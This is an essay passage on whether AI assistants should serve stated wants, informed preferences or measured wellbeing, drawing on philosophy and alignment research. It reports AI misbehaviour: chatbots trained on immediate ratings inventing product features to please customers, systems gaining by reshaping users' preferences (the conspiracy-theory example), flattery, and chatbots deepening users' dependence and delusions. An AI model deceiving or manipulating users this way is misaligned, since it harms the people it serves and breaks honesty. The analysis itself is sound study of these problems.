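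An obvious remedy is to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI promised to do after the GPT-4o episode. Denton and colleagues warn that websites which recommend videos and posts have already tried something similar. Companies found that clicks were a poor guide to what people valued, so they began measuring whether users kept coming back. But people also come back to things they are hooked on. Some people in Kirk's trial liked their chatbot less by the end but were sadder to leave it, and a measure based on return visits could count them as satisfied.

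Wellbeing is harder to use as a reward. If Marta is lonelier in December than she was in January, the cause could be any of several hundred conversations with her assistant, or her move. Asking people to rate advice once they know how it turned out would help with some requests, and those ratings are a form of informed preference.

### The case for doing what people ask

These are faults in how developers measure success. An assistant that really did what people asked could still be a good one, and the case for it is stronger than the flattery suggests.

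The case for aiming at stated wants starts with what people know about themselves. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and that when society interferes in someone's private choices it will probably interfere wrongly. An assistant that has read three paragraphs about Marta's job offer knows much less about her life than she does. People do mispredict their own feelings, often badly, but that counts against Mill's claim only if the assistant would predict them better.

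Whether an assistant knows more than Marta probably depends on the question. It may well know more about how quickly people generally get used to a pay rise, but it is unlikely to know more about how much she would miss a particular person.

An assistant can also help people who misjudge their own preferences while leaving the choice to them. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver, Alice, choosing among three routes. On her own, she picks the best route 90% of the time and mistakes the second-best for it the other 10%. An assistant that shared her tastes exactly and offered her its top two would leave her with the same two routes to confuse. With an assistant that offered her the best and the worst, she would always choose correctly. So an assistant with somewhat different preferences can serve her better than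 a perfect match. The result is theoretical, and it depends on which options the assistant drops, since she could not choose the best route if the assistant left it out.

Mill's more famous argument is that adults have a right to make their own mistakes as long as they don't harm others, and that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force them to do anything. Mill was writing about compulsion, and an assistant that declines to write Marta's letter doesn't compel her, since she can write it herself. The argument gets stronger as people come to rely on a few companies' assistants for most of their letters, forms and bookings, because a refusal is then harder to get around.

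However, Mill wrote that others may offer a person advice, and even press it on them, so long as that person remains the final judge. He also thought it right to pull back someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them, because they want to cross the river, not fall into it. Marta is in much the same position with the rent, except that an assistant always has time to warn her. On Mill's view, the assistant should mention the allowance and then write whichever letter she chooses.

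People also care about more than their own wellbeing. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman describes a preference as a ranking that takes account of everything the person thinks relevant, including duties and other people. Marta's wish to accept the job takes account of her brother's studies, which an assistant that aimed only at her wellbeing would leave out. But Hausman only partly supports aiming at stated wants, because he thinks preferences are good evidence of what benefits people only when those people are well informed and choosing with their own benefit in mind.

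The economist Robert Sugden goes further in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). He sees no reason to believe that people have a perfectly rational inner self, though many economists respond to people's mistakes by trying to work out what such a self would choose. Someone who wants cake on Monday and a diet on Tuesday may regard both choices as their own, and can reasonably want to be able to choose either. On this view, people value the opportunity to get what they want when they want it, and they have not asked anyone to correct their wants first.

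The last argument is that people can more easily hold an assistant to account if it aims at what they say they want. If Marta asks for an acceptance letter and gets a letter asking for money, she can point to her own words and complain. She can't do that if the assistant aims at what she would want after reflection, or at how satisfied she will be in five years, because its developers can always reply that she would eventually have agreed with its choice. This requires a good deal of trust, and a survey by Anthropic found that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

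### What people say they want from AI

The largest collection of stated wants comes from Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. A version of Claude interviewed 80,508 users in 159 countries and asked them what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Claude then sorted each answer into one main category.

| What people most wanted | Share |
| --- | --- |
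| To do better and more meaningful work | 18.8% |
| Personal growth, including emotional wellbeing and health | 13.7% |
| Help with organising their lives | 13.5% |
| More free time | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |

The rest mostly wanted to improve society, start businesses, learn or make art. When the interviewer asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards what they had described, 81% said yes. The interviewees had chosen to use Claude and then to talk about it, so they were probably more content than most.

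Many people began by talking about productivity, then turned to something else when the interviewer asked what it would make possible. Someone who wanted AI to automate their emails really wanted more time with their family. An assistant that handled the emails would have done what they first asked, but if more work had filled the free hour, they would not have had that time with their family. One or two questions were often enough for people to state the deeper want themselves.

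Among them, 11.7% also feared that AI would be too restricted or paternalistic, and 10.8% that it would agree with them too readily. One person in South Korea talked to Claude instead of a friend when their friendship was strained, lost the friend, and called the choice stupid. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it.

People can turn worries like these into stated wants. Someone who knows they tend to use screens to avoid friends can tell an assistant to ask, each time they use it, whether they have rung a friend yet. An assistant that follows this instruction serves the person's long-term interests without overruling their wishes.

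Aiming at stated wants would also help because people want different things. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that some people wanted AI models to be human-like and others objected. Even those who asked for truthfulness disagreed about what it meant, with some wanting sources, some expert opinions and some unpopular views. A single reward model blends these preferences. If raters split evenly between two answers, the Bradley-Terry formula gives both the same score, whether all the raters are indifferent or half would hate one answer and half the other.

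Letting each user set their own rules avoids that, but adapting an assistant to its user can make it too agreeable. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, 14 models agreed inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often. Giving the assistant a description of Marta's opinions therefore seems to make flattery more likely, though a rule she wrote, such as "tell me when I'm wrong", may protect her from it.

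### The addict and the stranger

A simpler defence of this kind of assistant is that people are better off whenever they get what they want. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains two well-known cases against this view.

Suppose somebody offers to inject you with an addictive drug that gives no pleasure. Every morning you will wake with a very strong desire for another injection, which will become painful unless you satisfy it within the hour, but you will always have plenty of the drug. Almost nobody would think this would make their life better. But if each satisfied desire makes a life better, you should accept, since you will satisfy a strong desire every day for the rest of your life.

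Parfit suggested counting only desires about one's life as a whole, or about large parts of it. Most people would rather not have the addiction, so by this standard the drug makes their lives worse. That is a good answer for a theory of wellbeing, but developers who measure success by the number of requests their assistant fulfils are still counting individual desires, like the desire for each injection. A chatbot would do very well by that measure if it made people want to talk to it every night and then talked to them.

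*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes a related danger. A system that collects rewards across many tasks can gain by steering its user towards the requests that are easiest to satisfy. The paper proposes a system that tries to do each task well but has no preference about which task it gets, although nobody yet knows how to build this at scale. A defender of stated wants can accept the underlying principle that an assistant should serve the wants people bring to it and should not cultivate new ones. But wants change with use even when nobody intends it, as they did among the people who talked to warm chatbots for a month.

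In Parfit's other case, you meet a stranger on a journey whose disease seems fatal. You feel for them and strongly want them to recover. They recover much later, when you have forgotten about it, and you never find out. It seems absurd to say that their recovery made your life better. One reply is to count only desires about one's own life, though that leaves some borderline cases, such as Marta's hopes for her brother.

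For an assistant, the better reply is that not every request has to benefit the person who makes it. Helping someone write an appeal for a stranger's medical costs is worth doing even if the writer gains nothing. The case therefore refutes the claim that fulfilling wants always improves the wisher's life, but it does not weaken Mill's or Sugden's arguments, because neither depends on that claim.

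### Badly worded wishes

The older objection that people may get exactly what they said, as King Midas did, applies only to a helper that ignores what they meant. Current assistants are fairly good at working that out.

The problem comes back when an assistant acts by itself for a long time, because no instruction covers everything. Suppose Marta asks for the cheapest flat within twenty minutes of her new office, and the assistant signs a lease on one above a nightclub. The assistant interpreted her request honestly, since she never mentioned noise, but the noise from the club will keep her awake until three in the morning.

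The usual remedy is to ask first, which is worthwhile if answering would take less time than a misunderstanding would waste on average. As a rough example, suppose the assistant has a 5% chance of having misunderstood Marta. If undoing a lease would take her 40 hours, going ahead without asking would waste two hours of her time on average, so the assistant should ask if she can answer in a minute. If the task is a shopping list she could correct in a minute, the expected loss is three seconds, and the question would be a nuisance.

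### Preferences and the values behind them

In *Beyond Preferences*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors make the more basic objection that preferences are the wrong thing to aim at. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, often on the spot, so a preference stated in one situation may be a poor guide to the next. Sometimes people have no preference at all. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort under a dictatorship may be unable to say that either is better, yet not consider them equal. Preferences also adapt to what is available, so a person who has only ever had bad jobs may ask for very little.

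Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think approval training suits limited tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or doing maths homework, where people can readily trade off cost against quality. They also point out that raters typically judge how helpful or harmless an answer is, not what they would like for themselves. The training therefore teaches a standard for good assistance rather than the raters' own preferences. They would prefer developers to say so and to let everyone affected help decide what the standard is.

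The good assistant they describe admits it doesn't know everything about the user's values. When a choice is hard, it helps the user understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It also respects other people's interests and may refuse to harm them.

Much of this is compatible with doing what people ask. Mill's adviser and the good assistant would both tell Marta about the allowance and leave the decision about moving to her. A defender of stated wants can also ask who will write the standard. AI companies write most of the rules today, although negotiation among everyone affected sounds fair, and a user's own words are one of the few checks on those companies.

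The two approaches differ when a request conflicts with what the person cares about. Suppose Marta, furious after the quarrel over money, asks for a message telling her brother that she will never pay for his studies. An assistant that follows stated wants might suggest waiting until morning, but it would write the message if she insisted. On Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account, her values can take priority over what she asks for in the moment, so the assistant might try harder to talk her out of it. It would have to judge from a few angry sentences whether she had really changed her mind or was only angry.

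## An assistant that aims at informed preferences

An assistant that suggests leaving Marta's angry message until morning is guessing what she will want once she has slept. It could treat all her requests this way and aim at her informed preferences instead of her stated wants. Philosophers developed the idea of informed preferences as an account of what is good for a person, and AI researchers have since looked for ways to approximate them.

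### From Sidgwick to Railton

Sidgwick's standard requires a person to foresee the consequences of every option and imagine them vividly. Richard Brandt tried to turn this ideal into something a real person could attempt. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which people repeatedly and vividly remind themselves of the relevant facts at the moments when those facts could affect what they want. Brandt counted the desires that survive this process as rational. If Marta wants the job only because her father sneered at her last one, the desire might fade if she reminded herself often enough that he sneers at every job.

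Both versions depend on what the informed person would want for herself, which can give silly results. A Marta who knew everything about the new city would have no reason to visit it before signing a contract, but the actual Marta would be wise to go. Peter Railton avoided this problem in two 1986 papers by asking what a fully informed version of someone would want their actual, uninformed self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a familiar glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. "Lonnie-Plus", who knows all about Lonnie's body and situation, would want him to want clear fluids instead.

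The table works through Marta's request for an acceptance letter in the same way.

| What Marta knows | What she would want |
| --- | --- |
| Only the salary | A letter that accepts the job |
| Also what the rent will cost | The housing allowance, and no move without it |
| Also how lonely she will be | Still to go if she gets the allowance, for her brother's sake |
| All of this, but choosing for the Marta who knows only the salary | A visit to the city, and a letter that asks for the allowance before accepting |

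An assistant that followed Railton would use the last row. It would word the letter so that Marta could still turn the job down, because she would want to if the employer refused the allowance.

### Comparing lives from the inside

David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single self could have all the information these theories require. People can learn some things about a life only by living it, so to compare moving with staying, the informed Marta would need to experience both. If she lived one life after the other, her memories of the first would affect how she experienced the second. Someone who has been famous for twenty years can't find out what village life is like for a person who has never left the village. Sobel considered wiping the person's memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end, but doubted that anyone could then weigh the lives properly.

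Connie Rosati added in 1995 that people's characters affect which facts they can appreciate. A timid Marta and a bold Marta could learn the same facts about the new city and be moved by different ones. If we changed Marta until she could appreciate every kind of life equally, she might be so unlike the real Marta that the real Marta would have no reason to listen to her.

Sobel also worried that a self who had known the best possible lives might find the person's actual life so limited that it would rather the person were dead. Railton's version helps a little, because the informed self must consider what it would want if it were about to take the actual person's place.

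These are serious problems for a theory that defines what is good in a whole life, but an assistant usually needs much less. Marta needs only one number and about ten seconds to see that the rent matters, without living two lives. The difficulty returns when someone asks whether to have a child or leave their religion, because the experience would change the person who has to judge it. Nobody knows what that person would want with full information, so an assistant would be wrong to claim that it did.

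### Why the informed self should have a say

Even if there is a definite answer to what the informed Marta would want, David Enoch's question in *Why Idealize?* (2005) remains: why should that matter to the actual Marta? It often makes sense to trust judgements made in good conditions. Someone who wants to know the time should look at a clock in decent light, because the time doesn't depend on what they see. But desire theorists hold that wanting something is what makes it good for a person, so there is no independent fact about which an informed desire could be more accurate. Enoch argued that they therefore have no good reason to replace actual desires with ideal ones, except to avoid embarrassing counterexamples to their theory.

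Sobel replied in 2009 that information gives people a more accurate view of what they want. The man with the unsuspected allergy wants a harmless slice of cherry pie, but the pie on the table would harm him. Telling him about the allergy lets him decide whether he wants that pie. This reply works well for plain mistakes, but less well when learning changes someone's tastes. A person who would stop enjoying thrillers after a literature degree isn't mistaken about thrillers now.

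An assistant could avoid Enoch's question by treating informed preferences as evidence of wellbeing, much as Hausman does. It would then consult a well-informed Marta for the same reason that someone turns on the light to read a clock. But other evidence, such as how people in her position turn out to fare, can outweigh her informed preferences.

### Wants that hardship has shaped

A person can also know all the facts and still want too little. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster used "adaptive preferences" for wants that people gain or lose without noticing because of what is available to them. He contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics did.

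Martha Nussbaum gave real cases in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Vasanti, a woman in India, stayed for years with a husband who beat her, and seems to have regarded the abuse as painful but part of a woman's lot. Nussbaum concluded that governments should not use preferences like these to decide what people are owed. She proposed a list of things everyone should be able to have or do, including bodily health and control over their surroundings.

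Better information would help in some of these cases. A woman may want to leave once she learns that the law would let her keep her savings. But she may know every fact about her options and still choose to stay, because the options are bad or because she has heard all her life that she deserves no better. If she were fully informed in Sidgwick's sense, she would have vividly imagined a better life, which might raise her expectations. That again raises Sobel's problem of how someone who grew up with less could know what it is like to have grown up with more.

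Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warned against assuming that deprived people can't judge for themselves. A woman who eats less than her husband may believe that she needs less food. Or she may know how hungry she is but eat less to avoid conflict because she has nowhere else to go. Facts about nutrition could help her if she is misinformed, but if she is avoiding conflict, she needs money or a place to live. Khader considers a preference a problem if it conflicts with basic flourishing and the person probably wouldn't have formed it in better conditions. She wants outsiders to work with the person concerned to decide what to do.

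If someone asks how to put up with unpaid overtime, an assistant could answer and also mention overtime law. Going further would mean relying on a view of what a good life includes, and the assistant would no longer be aiming only at what the person would want.

### Telling people before acting

The simplest way to approximate an informed preference is to inform the person and then ask what they want. The assistant tells Marta that the rent will use up her pay rise and that some employers pay a housing allowance. She then asks for a different letter. The assistant doesn't have to guess her informed preference because she has stated it.

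This works best for facts that fit in a sentence. Telling Marta that she will be lonely is unlikely to give her the vivid understanding that Sidgwick and Brandt had in mind. The assistant might do better to suggest that she spend a wet Tuesday evening alone in the new city, or talk to someone who moved there last year. Research on how people mispredict their feelings suggests that it could also usefully ask her what an ordinary day would be like after the first few months.

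The assistant also has to choose what to mention. Hundreds of facts are relevant to a change of job, and a letter that came with forty warnings would be worse than one with none.

### Ratings after the result

Developers could also train an assistant on better-informed ratings. Approval training usually relies on ratings that people give before they know how the advice turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested an alternative in which raters first see a simulated outcome, so developers don't have to wait for the real one.

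In the main experiment, a customer with a particular requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks a chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot can see the full list of features. The customer buys one product or none and rates the service. In the usual version of the training, the customer gives the rating immediately, while in the hindsight version the customer first learns whether the product meets the requirement. A large language model simulated the customers and compared the chatbot's answers, and the researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons for each task to train small chatbots.

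They also scored each purchase. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so someone who paid £500 when a £400 television would have done scored 0.8.

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the purchase score fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to invent features. In one case, it told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With hindsight ratings, both satisfaction and the purchase score rose.

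Liang and colleagues then had 200 people try chatbots that they had trained in these two ways.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction right after choosing (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots had a small difference in training: one learned from immediate ratings and the other from later ones. People liked them equally at first, but those who used the one trained on immediate ratings would on average have been better off buying nothing. Once they knew the result, they were about 0.8 standard deviations less satisfied than the other group, which is a large effect.

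However, the experiment made informed preferences unusually easy to find, because the researchers told participants what they needed and a single fact showed whether they had got it. To rate advice about Marta's move, a simulator would have to predict both her rent and how much she would miss her sister, and only the rent is fairly easy to predict.

Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to deceive, as long as it doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer. Raising false hopes then no longer earns a better rating. But the simulator's mistakes would still affect the advice. If it predicted that everyone makes friends within a month, the assistant would learn to recommend moving too often, even with no incentive to deceive.

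### The values behind a wish

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a much more ambitious proposal in 2004, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. In his starting example, Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so a helper who knows this should probably give him box B. Yudkowsky extended the idea to everyone's wishes about everything. A future superintelligent AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. It would act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted or where it couldn't tell. Nobody knows how to carry out such a calculation, and the further it goes beyond simple cases like Fred's, the harder it would be for anyone to check.

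*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that idealised preferences leave the hardest question unanswered, because somebody has to decide what counts as full information and which influences are distortions. Those decisions already require a view of what matters in life. An assistant needs such a view even to ask good questions. To find out whether someone values integrity, it might ask whether they would keep a promise under pressure, but it would have to understand integrity to think of that question.

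One proposal is for AI systems to represent people's values together with the reasons for them, instead of as a plain ranking. A ranking can show that someone puts their career above their relationships, but not whether they do so out of ambition or under pressure from others. In one of the proposal's examples, a user asks about health, and the assistant finds out that they care more about vitality and joy than about living as long as possible.

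Knowing the reason for a wish can reveal other ways to fulfil it. If the assistant understands that Marta wants the salary to pay for her brother's studies, it can look for a scholarship, and she might not need to move. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

### Forecasts that come true because of the assistant

The methods so far assume that there is an informed preference to discover. But what people want after reflection can depend on how someone led them through it. Suppose the assistant tells Marta true stories about people who moved for work. To use invented numbers, there is an 80% chance that she will want to go after a week's thought if it starts with those who flourished, and an 80% chance that she will want to stay if it starts with those who came home miserable. An assistant that predicts she will want to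 go, and therefore starts with the successes, will be right 80% of the time. One that predicts she will want to stay can be just as accurate by starting with the unhappy stories. A developer who only compared the forecasts with what people later wanted would find nothing wrong with either assistant.

Changing desires were a problem for theories of wellbeing before AI assistants existed. Brandt imagined a six-year-old who wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. If he no longer cares for roller coasters at fifty, it is hard to see why he should go. Partly because of cases like this, Brandt preferred to define wellbeing as happiness. An AI assistant makes the problem worse because it can change its user's desires.

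Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores −100 by his standards. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores each one at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, a system that adds up his satisfaction at each step will get a higher total from showing him three theories, because −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The same three steps total −300 by the original Bob's standards and +300 by the new Bob's.

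They compared eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count. The table gives six of them.

| Whose judgement the assistant follows | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| The person's at each moment | The assistant gains by making them easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Any change counts as a success if they come to approve of it |
| The person's at the start | They can't change their mind, or they end up hating the result |
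| That of the person they would have become without the assistant | The assistant can't help them grow beyond that, and may still influence them in bad ways |
| That of one "correct" version of the person, as in Yudkowsky's proposal | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every possible version's, acting only if none of them would prefer the assistant to do nothing | Often the assistant can do nothing |

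An assistant that goes by what people want at the start can fail them, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. If the assistant motivates him to become one, he will hate the life, but the assistant will keep encouraging him to write because it still follows his original ambition.

Having the assistant optimize only for the next few minutes doesn't solve the problem either. That would prevent slow manipulation, but it would also encourage clickbait, which pleases people now and disappoints them later. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no rule is ideal, but they take some comfort in how people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wants are changing.

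Hindsight ratings offer only partial protection. A shopper who finds out that a television lacks 8K resolution still wants 8K resolution, and so can judge the advice fairly. But suppose an assistant talks Marta into moving and then keeps her company every evening until she no longer minds having lost touch with her friends. A year later, she might rate the advice highly because her preferences have changed.

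The mathematics shows that systems could gain from changing people, but not how often they do. However, in the month-long trial with warm and cold chatbots, users of the warm ones became more eager to seek AI companionship, even though nobody had trained the chatbots to have that effect.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that assistants will inevitably influence what people want, and propose two limits on that influence. People should still endorse what happened when they look back from the end of the period, and the assistant should not have changed their wants too much or too fast. The second limit is important because the assistant may have changed people by the time they look back, which could affect what they endorse.

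Kanwal and Tran measure an assistant's influence by comparing a person's expected wants with what that person would be expected to want under some baseline, such as having no assistant. Suppose Marta's wish to live near her friends is 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. If after a year in the new city it would fall to 7 without an assistant but to 4 with one, the assistant's influence is 3 points. They would limit both the size of this gap at any moment and its total over time.

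They also propose that an assistant should not make people's beliefs less accurate. This would forbid lying to Marta about the rent, but it might allow the selective success stories, since each one is true. When an assistant is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open, for instance by helping Marta rent out her old flat for six months instead of giving it up.

Kanwal and Tran don't say how large the limits should be, and nobody can yet measure a person's wants precisely enough to enforce them. The choice of baseline also matters a lot. A student with no assistant might never come to love mathematics, so they suggest comparing an AI teaching assistant with a human tutor. A strict limit could also preserve an addiction, and they acknowledge that intervention may then be justified.

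### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

AI companies have to write rules for their models before philosophers agree, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have written rules that draw on informed preferences. In Claude's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to attend to both people's immediate desires and the goals behind them. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out any other bugs it notices, though it doesn't have to fix them. If the user wants a fix that Claude thinks is a bad idea, Claude can object but should then try to do it the user's way.

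Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection", which is a form of informed preference. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their own skills. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

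This test has the weakness that Carroll and colleagues describe. After a year of asking Claude instead of friends, a person may endorse the arrangement because they have got used to it. It would help to ask people early on how much they want to rely on an assistant and remind them of their answer later, though that would give more weight to their earlier preferences.

Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to care about people's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. They object to lecturing, excessive warnings, needless questions during simple tasks, and condescension about people's ability to make their own decisions. Claude can avoid imposing one idea of the good life by drawing on what people widely recognise, for instance that flattery and encouraging isolation are harmful and that moralising is disrespectful.

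OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take on more consequential work, they need to understand people's intentions and values, because instructions don't cover every situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, so this value is also relevant to reliance on AI.

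*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage on informed preferences. OpenAI tells its models to consider both what a user seems to want now and how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. For example, a model can point out that someone might regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism or worse.

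A model that followed these rules would not decide for Marta whether to send her angry message. The rules protect her less well from an assistant that steers her by choosing which considerations to raise.

Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases. The angry email seems fairly easy too, since waiting a night usually does no harm. Marta's job offer is harder, because the employer might hire someone else while she reflects. According to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI also said that its current models don't yet fully follow the new rules and that it is exploring training methods to change this.

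## An assistant that aims at measured wellbeing

Even a well-informed Marta can only predict what living in a new city will be like. A developer could instead ask her how life is going once she is there. An assistant that aimed at measured wellbeing would try to raise the scores she gives. It would judge a request by what usually happens to people's scores after they get that kind of help.

The assistant's developers would choose a measure, such as life satisfaction, and ask consenting users for a score every few weeks. They would then estimate how much of any change in scores came from the assistant, and adjust it to do more of whatever seemed to help.

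### What one person's scores can teach

The hardest step is estimating how much of a change came from the assistant. A reliable method is to give two randomly chosen groups different versions of it and compare their average scores. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people, where d is the difference in SD units. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If d is 0.1, a little less than the average effect of cash transfers on subjective wellbeing in poorer countries, each group needs about 1,570 people.

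A company with millions of users could find that many, but it would learn only the average effect. Suppose the assistant starts asking people whether they have talked a decision over with a friend, and this raises users' wellbeing by 0.1 SD on average. If the effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.3 SD, the question makes about 37% of users worse off, and Marta could be one of them.

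The assistant would need far too long to settle this from her own scores. Suppose her life satisfaction varies by about a point from week to week, and the assistant asks about friends every other week. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 0.2 points. To detect it as reliably as before, the assistant would need about 390 weeks with the question and 390 without, or 15 years in total. It couldn't test a move to another city this way at all.

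So the assistant would mostly treat Marta as a typical person who moves for work. It might know a lot about such people and still be wrong about her. Evidence about the group may also come too late to be useful. Denton and colleagues note that findings about long-term effects usually arrive after developers have built a model and rarely influence how they train it.

### Life satisfaction or mood

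The developers' choice of measure can determine what the assistant recommends. Suppose the assistant has a good forecast of what Marta's life will be like a year from now if she gets the housing allowance. The last column uses assumed standard deviations of 2 points for life satisfaction and 3 points for the balance of feelings.

| Measure | If she stays | If she goes | Difference in SD units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
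| Life satisfaction (0 to 10) | 7.0 | 7.5 | +0.25 |
| Balance of good and bad feelings (−10 to +10) | 4.0 | 2.5 | −0.50 |

An assistant that aims at life satisfaction would tell her to go, because she is proud of paying for her brother's studies. One that aims at affect would tell her to stay, because she will spend many evenings alone. Combining the two measures still requires choosing how to weight them. With equal weights, staying scores 0.125 SD higher, and going scores higher only if life satisfaction counts more than twice as much as affect.

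Real measures conflict in similar ways. The Swedish lottery prizes clearly raised life satisfaction but had no clear effect on happiness or mental health. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish with university students. The emotional benefit seemed to come mainly from more positive feelings, so developers who had tracked only sadness and anxiety might have concluded that the app did little.

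### Whether anyone can average the answers

These calculations assume that every step on a scale is the same size. If the steps differ in size, as in the example of the Kenyan and the Canadian, averages can mislead.

Suppose two people use version A of an assistant and rate their lives at 4 and 9, while two others use version B and both answer 6. Version A has the higher average, 6.5 against 6. But perhaps going from 4 to 6 improves a life much more than going from 6 to 9. If answers of 4, 6 and 9 stand for 2, 6 and 7 units of wellbeing, version A averages 4.5 units and version B averages 6, so version B is better even though higher answers still mean higher wellbeing.

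*The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) argues that this problem affects almost all research on happiness. The ranking of two groups' averages holds however the scale is stretched only if one group does at least as well as the other at every level. Bond and Lang think real data are unlikely ever to meet the conditions for such a ranking, and the data did not meet them in any of the nine prominent research areas they checked. The standard statistical models for ranked answers avoid the problem only if wellbeing is equally spread out in both groups.

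Lindqvist and colleagues tested the Swedish lottery result against this objection, and it held up well. They calculated how far they would have to stretch the scale to make the effect on life satisfaction disappear. The gap between the 0.1th and the 1st percentile, both very dissatisfied, would have to be more than 100 times as large as the gap between the 10th and the 99.9th, which is hard to believe. They also checked each point on the scale separately. Larger prizes raised the share of people above the high points and hardly changed the share above the low points, which is close to the pattern that no stretching can reverse.

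*A Happy Probability* (2024) suggests asking how close the steps on a wellbeing scale are to equal, since small departures might make no practical difference. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), Kaiser and Lepinteur scored these departures from 0, for perfectly equal steps, to 1, for a scale on which a single step contains all the difference. On a wellbeing scale from 0 to 10, a score of 0.1 means that steps typically differ from the average step by about 30%. In their experiments, most people's departures were small.

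Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 73 economics papers on wellbeing, with more than 28,000 estimates. They could reverse the direction of about 25% of the results by stretching the scale to a plausible degree, and about 60% with no limit on the stretching. Precise estimates and results from natural experiments were harder to reverse, which gives some reason to trust the lottery study.

The relative sizes of the effects were much less secure. Unemployment still looked bad and income still looked good after plausible stretching, but the amount of income that would make up for losing a job varied a lot. This is a bigger problem for an assistant than for most researchers. To advise Marta, it has to know whether a specific amount of money makes up for a specific amount of loneliness, not just that money is good and loneliness is bad.

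One solution is to compare medians. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) points out that the person in the middle stays in the middle however anyone stretches the scale. But an assistant that aimed only to raise the median could ignore its most miserable users, since making them more miserable wouldn't change the median.

The same wellbeing score may also mean different things for different people, or for one person at different times. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* discusses this problem. Comparing Marta only with herself avoids the differences between people, but it doesn't help if her own standards change after she moves.

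### The case for wellbeing as the goal

Despite these problems, a score has one large advantage over a wish because people give it after the event. Someone who predicts that a promotion will transform their life may be wrong, but a year later they know roughly how they feel. People also care a great deal about their own happiness and usually choose the option they expect to make them happier. An assistant that helped them become happier would give them much of what they want.

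*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares assistants with mentors, coaches and therapists. People trust these advisers with important matters partly because the advisers will tell them unwelcome things. A therapist who accepted every client's version of events would be a poor therapist. *Position* treats wellbeing as more than feeling good in the moment. A woman in labour can be in great pain and very happy, and an athlete can be proud of an exhausting session.

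Their most serious examples come from journalists' accounts of people who developed delusions while talking to chatbots. Families described weeks of growing reliance on the chatbot, withdrawal from other people and lost sleep, and some of these people ended up in hospital or jail. In one account, the user asked the chatbot for sanity checks and said they were under growing stress, but the chatbot continued the story. Each reply might have looked supportive to a rater who saw only that reply. These accounts can't show how common such cases are, but they suggest that somebody should look at how people fare over weeks.

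### The experience machine

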